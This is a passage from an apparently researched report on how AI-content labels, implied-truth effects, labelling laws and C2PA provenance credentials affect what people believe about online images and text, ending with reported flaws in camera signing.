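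The first experiment had 3,223 participants and 14 posts. An "AI-Generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a "False" label by 0.23 and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. These effects are small. If belief follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 puts the average person who saw the "AI-Generated" label at about the 44th percentile of people who saw no label.

In the second experiment, with 4,356 people and 29 posts, the researchers built labels from separate parts to measure each part's effect. A notice that AI had generated the image reduced belief by 0.18 standard deviations on average, and a notice that the image could mislead people reduced it by 0.14. A label with both notices reduced belief by 0.34 compared with no label, the largest effect in either experiment. The researchers found no sign that either notice strengthened the other's effect.

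In both experiments, the process label, "AI-Generated", had an effect on people's stated willingness to share that was close to zero (−0.04 and −0.07 standard deviations) and not significant. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all reduced willingness to share. "AI-Generated" most closely resembles the labels that several large platforms were using. A label that doesn't discourage sharing may suit a platform that labels every AI image, including harmless cartoons, but a platform that wants fewer people to pass on a fake photograph of an arrest needs to tell them that the photograph is misleading.

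People nevertheless treated the process label as information about truth. In the second experiment, they rated "AI-generated" as more helpful than "misleading" for judging whether the content was true, by 0.21 standard deviations. That was reasonable for these images, because a photograph is persuasive when it seems to record a real event, and an AI-generated image does not record one. Suppose AI made 60% of the misleading event photographs in a feed and 2% of the honest ones. An accurate AI label would then multiply the odds that a photograph is misleading by 30. Text is different, because a sentence can be equally true whoever wrote it.

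But all the images in these experiments were fakes, so any fall in belief looked like a success. The experiments can't show how the same label would affect an honest illustration made with AI, or a real photograph that a detector had flagged by mistake. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research on content that is not misleading.

### A real photograph that nearly half of people took for AI

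In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written largely by academics. The article came with either the original agency photograph or a closely matched image from OpenAI's DALL·E, with or without a caption giving the image's source. Participants chose whether to sign up for the site's newsletter before saying whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

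| Image | Said it was AI | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, credited | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without captions, people were as likely to judge the real photograph to be AI-generated as they were the AI image. With captions on both, 42.9% judged the real photograph to be AI-generated and 51.6% the AI image, which gives a d′ of about 0.22 for recognizing origin, not truth. That is very low, given that the captions stated the origin. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, where the survey introduced the message as the work of an AI, nearly everyone identified the author correctly. A small caption under a news photograph is closer to how people usually encounter these labels, and some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants also said they had missed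 the label at first.

The differences between the newsletter figures are small and not significant. But people who believed the image was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter than people who believed it was real, and they also rated the outlet's quality lower. This was true even among people who had seen the real photograph.

Adena and colleagues interpret the ten-point gap as a sign that suspicion of AI drives readers away from a news site, but the evidence for cause and effect is weaker than the gap suggests, because they randomly assigned the images people saw but not what people believed about them. Someone who found the article poor may have been quicker to suspect the picture. The researchers therefore used the captions, which they had also assigned randomly. The label on the AI image raised the share of people who thought it was AI by about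 six points, while the credit on the real photograph lowered that share by about four, so the two effects differed by about ten points. Using only that difference, they found that believing the image was AI lowered ratings of the outlet, but their estimate for newsletter sign-ups was too imprecise to show whether the belief affected those too. The method also assumes that the difference between the captions affected people's opinion of the outlet only through their belief about the image. That could be wrong if, for example, some readers thought better of the site for being open about using AI.

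### What the missing comparisons hide

The six studies are hard to combine because they left out different things:

| Study | True content | False content | Human-made items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lin and Zhang | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | One policy article | No | Not compared |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Messages with errors corrected | No | No |
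| Wittenberg and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Adena and colleagues | One news article | No | A real photograph |

Only the top two bear directly on discernment, and neither gives a d′ for truth because they measured average ratings rather than decisions to accept or reject. In the British study, the perceived accuracy of one article fell by 4% of the scale, which is a loss if the article was accurate but would have been a gain if it had been wrong.

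Altay and Gilardi put the "AI-generated" label on human headlines as well as AI ones, which let them test whether the label works by drawing attention to real flaws in AI text. The human headlines lost about as much credibility as the AI ones, so people were reacting to the label and not to anything it had helped them see in the text. The result also shows that a human writer's work can lose credibility when a platform labels it by mistake.

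### Aversion to AI and faith in machines

Researchers usually explain these results by either algorithm aversion or the machine heuristic. Algorithm aversion, also called aversion to AI, is a tendency to trust a result less because a machine produced it. Wang and colleagues note that it tends to appear when people have machine errors in mind and when a task is subjective. The machine heuristic is a rule of thumb that machines are objective, accurate and unbiased. An AI label should lower belief if people are averse to AI and raise it if they rely on the machine heuristic. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect better discernment, because both describe reactions to the source, which would apply to true and false content alike.

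Aversion fits the lower ratings of labelled headlines and of the basic-income article. People seem averse to the idea of AI rather than to what it writes, since Altay and Gilardi's participants preferred ChatGPT's headlines when they were unlabelled. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) likewise found that people trusted health information from a language model more than information from human professionals, whatever the label, but trusted information labelled as human more than information labelled as AI.

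The penalty also seems to depend on what people expect a human to contribute. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analysed 990 evaluations of writing and found that disclosure damaged trust most in social and interpersonal texts, where readers missed sincerity and effort. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosure lowered trust because the use of AI seemed less legitimate. Legitimacy concerns the writer's conduct, so a reader can think it was improper to use AI for a condolence letter without thinking that the letter contains mistakes.

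The machine heuristic has more support for dry, numerical subjects. According to *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, some older studies of automated news, mostly about topics such as weather and financial results, found that readers considered machine-written reports more credible and objective than human-written ones. Others found no difference or the opposite.

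Lin and Zhang need both explanations for their result. They suggest that the label made false posts seem objective, while the stereotype of AI as competent but cold made people value the explanations in accurate posts less. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and it doesn't explain why coldness would count against an accurate post about washing food but not against a false one. As aversion predicts, participants with more negative attitudes to AI showed a larger drop in credibility for accurate food posts and a smaller rise for false ones. But even among these participants, the label raised the credibility of the false food posts by 0.69 points.

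Alternatively, people who saw the red line may have judged the label instead of the post. They would then give true and false posts similar scores, which is roughly what happened. To test this, researchers could measure how long people spend reading posts with and without the label.

The null result on persuasion doesn't show which explanation is right. Aversion and the machine heuristic may have cancelled out, or the arguments may have been good enough that people didn't care who had made them. Neither explanation is needed for Wittenberg and colleagues' results, since knowing that a model produced a picture of an event is a good reason to doubt the event took place.

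Some of the apparent aversion comes from a misunderstanding about how much AI did. In a second experiment, in March 2024, Altay and Gilardi gave about 3,000 people in the US and UK different definitions of "AI-generated". The label lowered ratings by about the same amount when people got no definition as when they were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It had no significant effect when they were told that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. Without a definition, then, people assume that no human was involved. One of Adena and colleagues' participants likewise concluded from the caption under the picture that AI had written the whole article.

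This may also explain an odd result in the British study. Before the article, half the participants read a short text about generative AI, which mentioned that news organisations had started using it to help produce reports. Wang and colleagues expected this text to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Judging from their figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points without the text and only about 0.08 with it. They suggest that the text made AI seem more normal. It may also have led readers to picture a journalist using a tool rather than a machine working alone.

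If familiarity matters this much, the size of the penalty will change over time. Five of the six studies collected their data in 2023 or 2024. More than half of the British participants asked about generative AI at the time had heard little or nothing about it, or weren't sure. Credibility may also be moving in opposite directions for text and images. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes a meta-analysis of 24 publications with 33,801 participants, in which more recent studies found AI-generated text more credible, while scepticism towards misleading images had grown.

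More precise wording could remove the part of the penalty that comes from misunderstanding. In a 2026 study described in Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". But this gives a publisher that wants to avoid the penalty a reason to call everything "AI-assisted", no matter how little its staff did. Altay and Gilardi's definitions are harder to misuse because they specify what the journalist and the AI each did, which an editor or a regulator could check.

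## What readers infer when a label is missing or wrong

When some items in a feed carry a label, people draw conclusions about the items that don't. If a platform labels AI images, an unlabelled image may look more like a real photograph, and the claim beside it may seem more believable. Researchers first measured this effect with fact-checking labels, which concern whether a claim is true rather than where content came from.

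### The implied truth effect

After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began marking some false news stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested how this warning affects the stories that don't have it. In summer 2017 they showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw the warning on half of the false headlines. The table gives the average perceived accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1:

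| Headline | Group without warnings | Group with some warnings |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | – | 0.187 |
| False, no warning | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, no warning | 0.530 | 0.542 |

The warning lowered belief in the headlines that carried it and slightly raised belief in the headlines without it, whether they were true or false. This rise, called the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the warning's direct effect in the study's regression (0.011 against 0.032).

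The inference behind it is reasonable. Pennycook and colleagues model a reader who has a prior belief about a headline, and who also has some idea of how often fact-checkers check headlines and how often they get them wrong. By Bayes' theorem, this reader should believe a headline less if it has a warning and more if it doesn't. In the simplest case, fact-checkers check a share q of all headlines, make no mistakes and put a warning on every false one they find. A missing warning then multiplies the odds that a headline is true by

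$$\frac{P(\text{no warning}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{no warning}\mid\text{false})}=\frac{1}{1-q}$$

In the experiment, half of the false headlines had warnings, which doubled the odds that a headline without one was true, from 1:1 to 2:1. Of the 18 headlines without a warning, 12 were true. But the six false ones gain as much credibility from the missing warning as the true ones do.

Participants had to guess how much checking had taken place, and many overestimated it. Of those asked about the headlines without warnings, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified them. Another 28.3% said neither that the headlines had been verified nor that they were still unchecked.

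In a second experiment, in 2019, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. People who saw no stamps would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Another group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, and would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped ones. A further group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. This made it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines, and the implied truth effect disappeared. This group was even slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps.

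The "FALSE" stamps still reduced willingness to share false headlines, from 29.8% to about 21% when averaged over stamped and unstamped ones. But if both effects had stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would have increased the sharing of false news overall. The side effect should shrink as fewer false headlines are stamped, because 1/(1 − q) gets closer to 1, but this depends on readers knowing how few are stamped.

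### What a missing AI label says about origin

The same reasoning applies to AI labels, with coverage in place of the share of headlines checked. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 images in a feed are AI-made, and that the platform labels 30% of those and no real photographs. That makes 90 labels and leaves 210 AI images among 910 unlabelled ones, so an unlabelled image is still AI-made with a probability of 23%. At 90% coverage, only 30 of the 730 unlabelled images are AI-made, or 4%. If a is the share of images that are AI-made and s is the coverage, then

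$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{no label})=\frac{a(1-s)}{1-as}$$

| Coverage | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made, if 30% of all images are | The same, if 80% of all images are |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 80% |
| 30% | 23% | 74% |
| 60% | 15% | 62% |
| 90% | 4% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 4% |

In a feed where 30% of images are AI-made, labelling only 30% of those hardly helps. Someone who takes every unlabelled image for a real photograph will be wrong almost 25% of the time, compared with 30% if there were no labels. The table also shows that platforms need higher coverage as AI images become more common. If 80% of images are AI-made and 90% of those are labelled, about 29% of the unlabelled images are still AI-made, which leaves viewers about as uncertain as they would be in the first feed with no labels.

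High coverage also has a drawback, because it gives people good reason to trust unlabelled images, including the few AI images the platform fails to label. These are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose 30 of the 300 AI images are deliberate fakes, whose makers leave them undeclared and remove any hidden marks. The platform could label the other 270 and truthfully report 90% coverage while missing every fake.

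The claim beside an image can be false even when a reader correctly infers that the image is a real photograph. One post in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study of image labels paired a real photograph of litter with the false claim that the climate group Extinction Rebellion had left it in Hyde Park. That post would have no label even if AI images were labelled perfectly.

A missing AI label is evidence of truth only if false claims come with AI images more often than true claims do. In the earlier example, AI made 60% of the misleading event photographs in a feed and 2% of the honest ones. If every AI image were labeled, a missing label would multiply the odds that a photograph is honest by about 2.5 (0.98 ÷ 0.40). If only 30% were labeled, it would multiply them by about 1.2.

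### The implied authenticity effect

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether people draw this kind of conclusion from AI labels. In April 2025, 877 German Instagram users looked at 12 mock Instagram posts, mostly on politics. Six had authentic photographs from news outlets and six had images made or altered with AI. For each post, participants rated whether the event in the image had really happened. One group saw no labels. The other two saw labels on three randomly chosen AI images. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

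The "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived authenticity of images that carried it by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. The "Misleading" label had almost the same effect, perhaps because the small print under both labels said the post contained AI media. Across the two labelled groups, the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). This implied authenticity effect was about a fifth as large as the direct effect and would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile.

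Part of the rise may have been an improvement, because ratings rose more for authentic photographs (0.024, statistically significant) than for unlabelled AI images (0.011, not significant). If that pattern is real, the labels mainly made people more willing to believe in events that had happened. But the difference between the two increases was not significant, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say the study was too small to support strong conclusions about it.

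The effect is also much smaller than the labels would have justified. With three of the AI images labelled, 6 of the 9 unlabelled images were authentic, compared with 6 of 12 without labels. Someone who knew only those numbers should have raised their estimate that an unlabelled image was authentic from 50% to 67%, but the ratings rose by only about two points out of 100. Participants didn't know the numbers and could also judge each image by its content, but most of them apparently inferred little from a missing label.

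Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that even a small rise in belief could do real harm across all the unlabelled misinformation on a platform. With effects of this size, labels would still reduce average belief in AI fakes if they covered more than about a sixth of them. But this calculation leaves out false posts with real photographs. Those posts never carry an AI label, so labelling can only make people believe them more.

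### Judging the label instead of the claim

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 social media posts, each with a short caption and an image, to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. There were six posts for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image, so some false posts had real photographs. Most posts came from fact-checking sites. The researchers couldn't find enough true claims with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false posts that had AI images to make them true. One rewritten caption correctly announced that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the series *Wednesday*.

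Participants answered yes or no to a question about each claim. The control group saw no labels. The labelling group saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of all 12 AI images. In the mislabelling group, the label was missing from four of the AI images and appeared on four of the human-made ones.

The researchers set out three rival hypotheses about how labels work:

| Hypothesis | How people react to labels | Expected result |
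|---|---|---|
| Context-label | They think harder about every post | Better judgements of all posts |
| Image-label | They think harder about posts with a label | Better judgements of posts with labelled images |
| Rely-on-label | They take a label as a sign that the claim is false | More labelled posts judged false and more unlabelled posts judged true, whatever the facts |

The next table shows how often people judged each kind of post correctly. The right-hand column combines the labelling and mislabelling groups. The percentages are approximate, calculated from the paper's regression for a typical participant and post.

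| Post | No labels | With labels | Effect of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 84% | 86% | Better |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 40% | Worse |
| False claim, human-made image | 72% | 68% | Worse |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 36% | Not significant |

For false claims with AI images, the paper reports 82.1% without a label and 84.9% with one. An experiment limited to misleading AI images, like Wittenberg and colleagues', would have found only this improvement.

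With labels, people became worse at recognising true claims that came with AI images and believed more of the false claims that came with real photographs. These results fit the rely-on-label hypothesis. If labels had made people think harder, they should have become better at recognising the true claims. The labels had no measurable effect on how confident people were in their answers.

The groups with labels scored lower at telling true claims from false ones (d′ = 0.41) than the control group (d′ = 0.47). The difference is tiny (0.05 standard deviations) and barely significant (p = 0.046), so the safest reading is that the labels did not help. Response bias did not differ significantly between the groups.

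The table shows how d′ could fall slightly. The labels lowered belief in true claims by about two points on average. Belief in false claims hardly changed overall, because it fell by about three points for claims shown with AI images and rose by about three for those shown with human-made ones. In a real feed, labels with effects of this size would reduce overall belief in false claims only if more than about half of the false posts with images used AI. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that photographs taken out of context or deceptively cropped are still a pressing problem.

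They offer two explanations for the extra belief in false claims with real photographs. One is an implied truth effect, in which people assume that the platform labels all false content, so they believe what is unlabeled. The other is distraction, in which people watch for AI and pay less attention to ordinary misinformation. An implied truth effect should also have raised belief in true claims with real photographs. That belief rose by less than one point, which was not significant, so distraction remains a serious possibility.

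The study's design limits how far the results apply elsewhere. The instructions asked people to identify posts with false claims, which may be partly why they were so suspicious. Even without labels, they believed only about 40% of the true claims. The instructions also told the groups with labels that the platform had a labelling system. On a real platform, many people won't know this, and someone who has never noticed an AI label can't conclude anything from its absence. In focus groups held before the survey, some of the 18 participants had never heard of AI labels.

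### Why the headline study found nothing

Altay and Gilardi put AI labels on news headlines and found no such spillover onto unlabelled ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that text and images may affect people differently. That can't be the whole explanation, since Pennycook and colleagues found their effect with news headlines. However, those headlines came with pictures, and the warnings were about whether the headlines were true.

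Sample size may matter more. The side effects in these studies range from about one to three points out of 100 on belief, and Altay and Gilardi divided their participants among several groups, so they could easily have missed a one-point effect. Even their "False" labels, which gave people a strong reason to trust the unlabelled headlines, did not significantly raise belief in those headlines. People seem to react much more to a visible label than to a missing one.

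Labels might also make people more suspicious of unlabelled items, by reminding them that AI content is around. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes research on a "Replicant Effect", in which people penalise AI-written content when they believe they are looking at a mixture of AI and human work. On Amazon, where readers have no reliable way to check who wrote a book, suspicion can fall on any title. A few labels in a feed could therefore reassure some people about the unlabelled items while making others more suspicious. The small average effects may partly result from these reactions cancelling out, although none of the experiments separated them.

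### When the label is wrong

In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' mislabelling group, 4 of the 12 labels were on human-made images, and a third of the AI images had no label. People still relied on the labels. Compared with the labelling group, they were worse at rejecting false claims with AI images and better at accepting true ones, as would happen if they followed the label where it appeared and did without it elsewhere. The two groups did not differ significantly in d′ or in their judgements of posts with human-made images, though only four of those posts had a wrong label.

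People could hardly tell that anything was wrong. Afterwards, 72% of the mislabelling group said they had seen AI images without a label, but so did 67.3% of the labelling group, who had seen none. For human-made images with a wrong label, the figures were 52.8% and 48.9%. The wording of the questions may have encouraged people to say yes, but that applies to both groups, and the gaps between them are only four or five points. A platform therefore can't count on its users to notice mistakes.

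Many focus group participants said they would lose confidence in labels if they saw mislabelled images, but people who can't spot the mistake won't lose confidence until someone else exposes it. Participants were generally more worried about unlabelled AI images than about real images labelled as AI-generated, and a few were surprised that a real image could get an AI label at all. However, one group said that people might come to doubt events such as the Holocaust if a platform labelled historic photographs as AI-generated.

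Wrong labels can be common even when a detector is fairly accurate. Suppose a platform's software correctly labels 90% of AI images as AI-made but also mislabels 5% of real photographs. If 300 of 1,000 images are AI-made, the software labels 270 of them and 35 real photographs, so about one label in nine is wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 are AI-made, it labels 45 of them and about 47 real photographs, so about half of the labels are wrong. The platform could make the software more cautious about applying labels, but it would miss more AI images.

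Meta hurriedly changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after a backlash from users who thought the platform had falsely flagged their images, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Some were photographers who had retouched a real photograph with an AI tool, and the original label suggested that the whole picture was synthetic.

The "AI info" label is harder to get wrong because it is less specific. It is accurate on both a wholly synthetic image and a retouched photograph, but viewers can't tell which they are looking at from the label alone. If it appears on 300 synthetic images and 100 real photographs with small AI edits, a quarter of the labeled images are real photographs. The label links to further details, but viewers have to open it to see them.

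### Which labels the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use generative AI systems, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts. Providers, which make the systems, must mark the output in a form that software can read, so only the deployers' disclosures are directly visible to readers.

Both duties are now in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable for providers. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply immediately. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the extra time did not apply to the other transparency duties.

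A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can use its measures to show that they comply with the law. Organisations that don't sign have to show the authorities that their own methods are good enough. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that signed the section for providers.

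Even perfect compliance would leave a lot of AI content in the EU without a visible label:

- An AI image that nobody would mistake for a real person, place or event is not a deepfake, so the duty to label deepfakes doesn't apply.
- The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.
- Content that organisations published before the duties began doesn't need a label now, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update enforcement begins as the digital omnibus reshapes the timeline*, from the Luxembourg business federation. It puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

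Europeans who conclude that an unlabelled image is not AI-made will sometimes be wrong, even when everyone has obeyed the law. Most participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups wanted a simpler rule, with a label on every AI image.

Since September 2025, China has required both a visible label and hidden metadata on all AI-generated text, audio, images and video, as Pawelczyk and colleagues describe. The rule penalises people who remove labels and people who label human-made content as AI-generated. If platforms and users complied fully, a missing label in China would be strong evidence that a person made the content.

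The Trump administration repealed a 2023 executive order that had promoted watermarking standards, leaving much of US labeling policy to the states. Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content* lists California's new disclosure law and state laws on election deepfakes among the current rules. The California law, the AI Transparency Act, requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio those systems create, and to offer users the option of a visible one. A 2025 amendment set the law to take effect on 2 August 2026 and gave large platforms until 1 January 2027 to start showing people the origin data they find in uploaded files. Until then, a Californian may see no label on an AI image even if the provider has complied with the law, because the visible disclosure is optional.

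### How much AI content carries a label

Most large platforms rely mainly on uploaders to declare realistic AI content, the method the focus group participants considered least reliable. Platforms also automatically label the output of their own AI tools, and some read signed metadata, which uploading or a screenshot can remove.

Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports that Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, checked Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands. Its software flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11, as containing AI media, and 70% of the AI media looked realistic. Only two of the flagged files (about 0.06%) disclosed the use of AI.

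Resemble AI has a commercial interest in finding undisclosed AI, and its detector will have made some mistakes, but only an enormous number of them would change the conclusion. If the software had wrongly flagged 2% of the real files, about 700 of the 3,379 flags would be false, and coverage would still be below 0.1%. Some of the remaining ads may not have needed a label under any rule, but this makes no difference to a viewer. At such low coverage, an ad without a label is about as likely to contain AI media as any other ad, so the missing label carries almost no information.

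The evidence on music is much thinner. YouTube Music announced on 14 October 2026 it was starting to label songs made mainly with generative AI. Two weeks later, Token Runner's *The Label That Isn't There* (2026) looked at nine uploads by three acts that the music press had described as AI-made, and found the label on none of them. The test included no song known to have the label, so the method could have missed labels that were there. YouTube also had not said the rollout was complete.

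On 2 December 2026, Meta announced stricter rules that require labels on realistic AI images, video and audio on Instagram and Facebook. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, notes that this puts more of the responsibility on creators. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, when Meta detects undisclosed AI content that needs a label, it will limit the content's reach and notify the creator, who can then add the label or ask for a review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer be recommended to new audiences. Obviously unreal content and images with minimal edits are exempt.

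The right to a review should help photographers whose pictures Meta flags by mistake, and the loss of reach gives creators who depend on recommendations a reason to be honest. Harrison Dupré doubts whether Meta will enforce the rule effectively, given how much undisclosed AI content is already on its platforms. The penalty applies only to content Meta detects, so someone whose fakes escape detection has no new reason to label them. If most other creators comply, people will have better grounds to trust unlabelled posts, and those fakes will appear among them.

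## Content Credentials and trust in a file's recorded origin

Labelling AI images does little about fakes whose makers hide how they made them. Provenance credentials can help by letting viewers check where a real picture came from. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect attention to shift from spotting synthetic content to validating real content. Their report, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, comes from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA.

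### From the camera to the badge

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the C2PA standard. The credential reaches a reader in five steps.

1. The camera records claims about the picture, which the standard calls assertions. They might include the camera model, the time and the location.
2. The camera calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the bytes it covers, and signs the hash and the assertions with a secret key. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, the signed package is called a manifest. A certificate, similar to those that secure websites use, links the key to a signer.
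3. An editor at the newspaper crops and brightens the picture in software that supports the standard. The software lists both changes, keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history and signs a new manifest for the new version.
4. The reader's app validates the manifest. It checks that the hash still matches the file, that the signature is good and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers.
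5. The app displays the result at one of four levels of detail.

| Level | What it offers | What a reader might see on the flood picture |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A sign that a credential exists | A small pin-shaped icon |
| L2 | A short summary | The newspaper's name as signer, the date, and the fact that a camera took the picture |
| L3 | The full history | The crop, the change in brightness and the camera's original record |
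| L4 | All the technical data, for investigators | Certificates and hashes, usually in a separate tool |

The camera may record an assertion such as location, or the photographer may type it in afterwards, and the signature protects it either way. In its display guidance, C2PA therefore asks apps to show the source at L2 and L3, with wording such as "Recorded by the capture device" or "Entered by the creator", though users can't see the difference at L1. C2PA also tells designers not to add a "valid" mark, since the icon alone should indicate that the record passed.

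For a Content Credential, "trusted" means only that the signer is on the app's list, but in everyday speech the word also suggests that the content is reliable. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a British trial in October 2026 as a way to spot "trusted government content". A credential can show that the government published a video, but not that the figures in it are right.

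### What a valid, incomplete or invalid record shows

| Record | What the checks establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, signer on the list | The record and the protected parts of the file are unchanged since a known signer signed them | Whether the assertions are true, and whether the caption is |
| Valid, signer not on the list | The same, but the app can't confirm who signed | Whether the signer is dishonest or just uses another list |
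| Incomplete | Part of the history is intact, but something happened without a record | Whether that was a harmless crop or a forgery |
| Invalid | At least one check failed | Whether anyone meant to deceive |
| None | Nothing | Where the file came from |

Content Credentials may not cover everything in a signed file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is a security analysis by researchers from a university, a forensics company and the US National Security Agency. They point out that the standard lets a signer leave some parts of a file outside the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left out location data, for privacy. The researchers changed the location in a signed picture, and a validation tool displayed the false location without a warning. They were also able to replace the timestamp on a signed picture, because nothing in the signed data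 refers to it.

If someone passed off an old flood in another country as last night's, a reader would most want to know the date and place. Golaszewski and colleagues propose signing a dated assertion along with the rest, which would prevent the timestamp swap. They report that Google's phone and version 2.3 of the standard, released in January 2026 (C2PA, 2026), incorporated some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

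An invalid record is weak evidence that a file is fake. A picture from a pilot programme by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Under the display guidance, a record without a trusted timestamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires.

Incomplete records will probably be the most common kind of flawed record for some time. If the newspaper's editor crops the flood picture in software that doesn't support the standard, the hash in the camera's record will no longer match the file. C2PA's guidance suggests showing the record anyway with a warning such as "These Content Credentials contain incomplete provenance." But it also recommends hiding a record whose link to the file has failed validation, as this one's would. One app might therefore show a warning and another show nothing. The guidance is hard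 to improve because honest crops and malicious edits both change the file's bytes, and the hash can't distinguish between them.

Whether a warning about an incomplete record should lower trust depends on what causes the gaps. Suppose a feed has 100 honest pictures and 10 deceptive ones, all with credentials, and unsupported software has left gaps in the records of 40 honest pictures and 6 deceptive ones. The warning is slight evidence of deception, since it appears on 60% of deceptive pictures and 40% of honest ones. But someone who assumed that every picture with a warning was deceptive would be wrong about 40 of the 46, or 87%.

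### When the record disappears

C2PA does not protect against someone removing the whole manifest from a file. Manifests are also often lost by accident, through a screenshot, re-encoding or an ordinary upload. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". If 5% of authentic pictures reach viewers with a valid credential and no fakes do, a missing credential multiplies the odds that a picture is authentic by 0.95, which is little reason to doubt it.

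Software can sometimes recover a lost record if the signer also stored a copy online. An invisible watermark in the picture can carry an identifier that leads to the copy. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a watermark carries less information than a manifest but may survive long enough to reconnect the picture to the full record. Software can instead calculate a fingerprint, a code based on how the picture looks, and compare it with stored codes. Young and colleagues favour watermarks for results that the public sees, and would keep fingerprints for investigators, who can inspect possible matches by hand. Neither method would stop a skilled attacker, since researchers have shown that they can remove even robust watermarks with little loss of picture quality.

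More devices now create credentials. Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA support in October 2023, and Young and colleagues list models from Google, Nikon and Canon among those that followed. In May 2026, Canon began rolling out a system for news organisations that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks a picture's history (Canon, 2026). C2PA (2026) reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications. A credential helps readers only if it survives until the file reaches them. California's 2027 rules will require large platforms to preserve such data where technically feasible.

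### The Nikon camera that signed an AI-made picture

Besides being stripped from a file, which leaves the viewer without evidence, a provenance record can be false and put a badge on a fake. Nikon's Z6 III camera had this second problem soon after Nikon added Content Credentials to it on 27 August 2025. The photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one, would sign a picture that included an image from a camera without C2PA support. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported the flaw on 4 September and noted that Nikon called the feature a beta version.

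According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Horshack then used AI to make a picture of a pug flying a plane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and grafted the data onto a file from a second Z6 III that had no credentials. He used the multiple-exposure mode again to get the first camera to sign the result. The signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI image rather than a photograph of a screen, and its signature from a real camera was valid.

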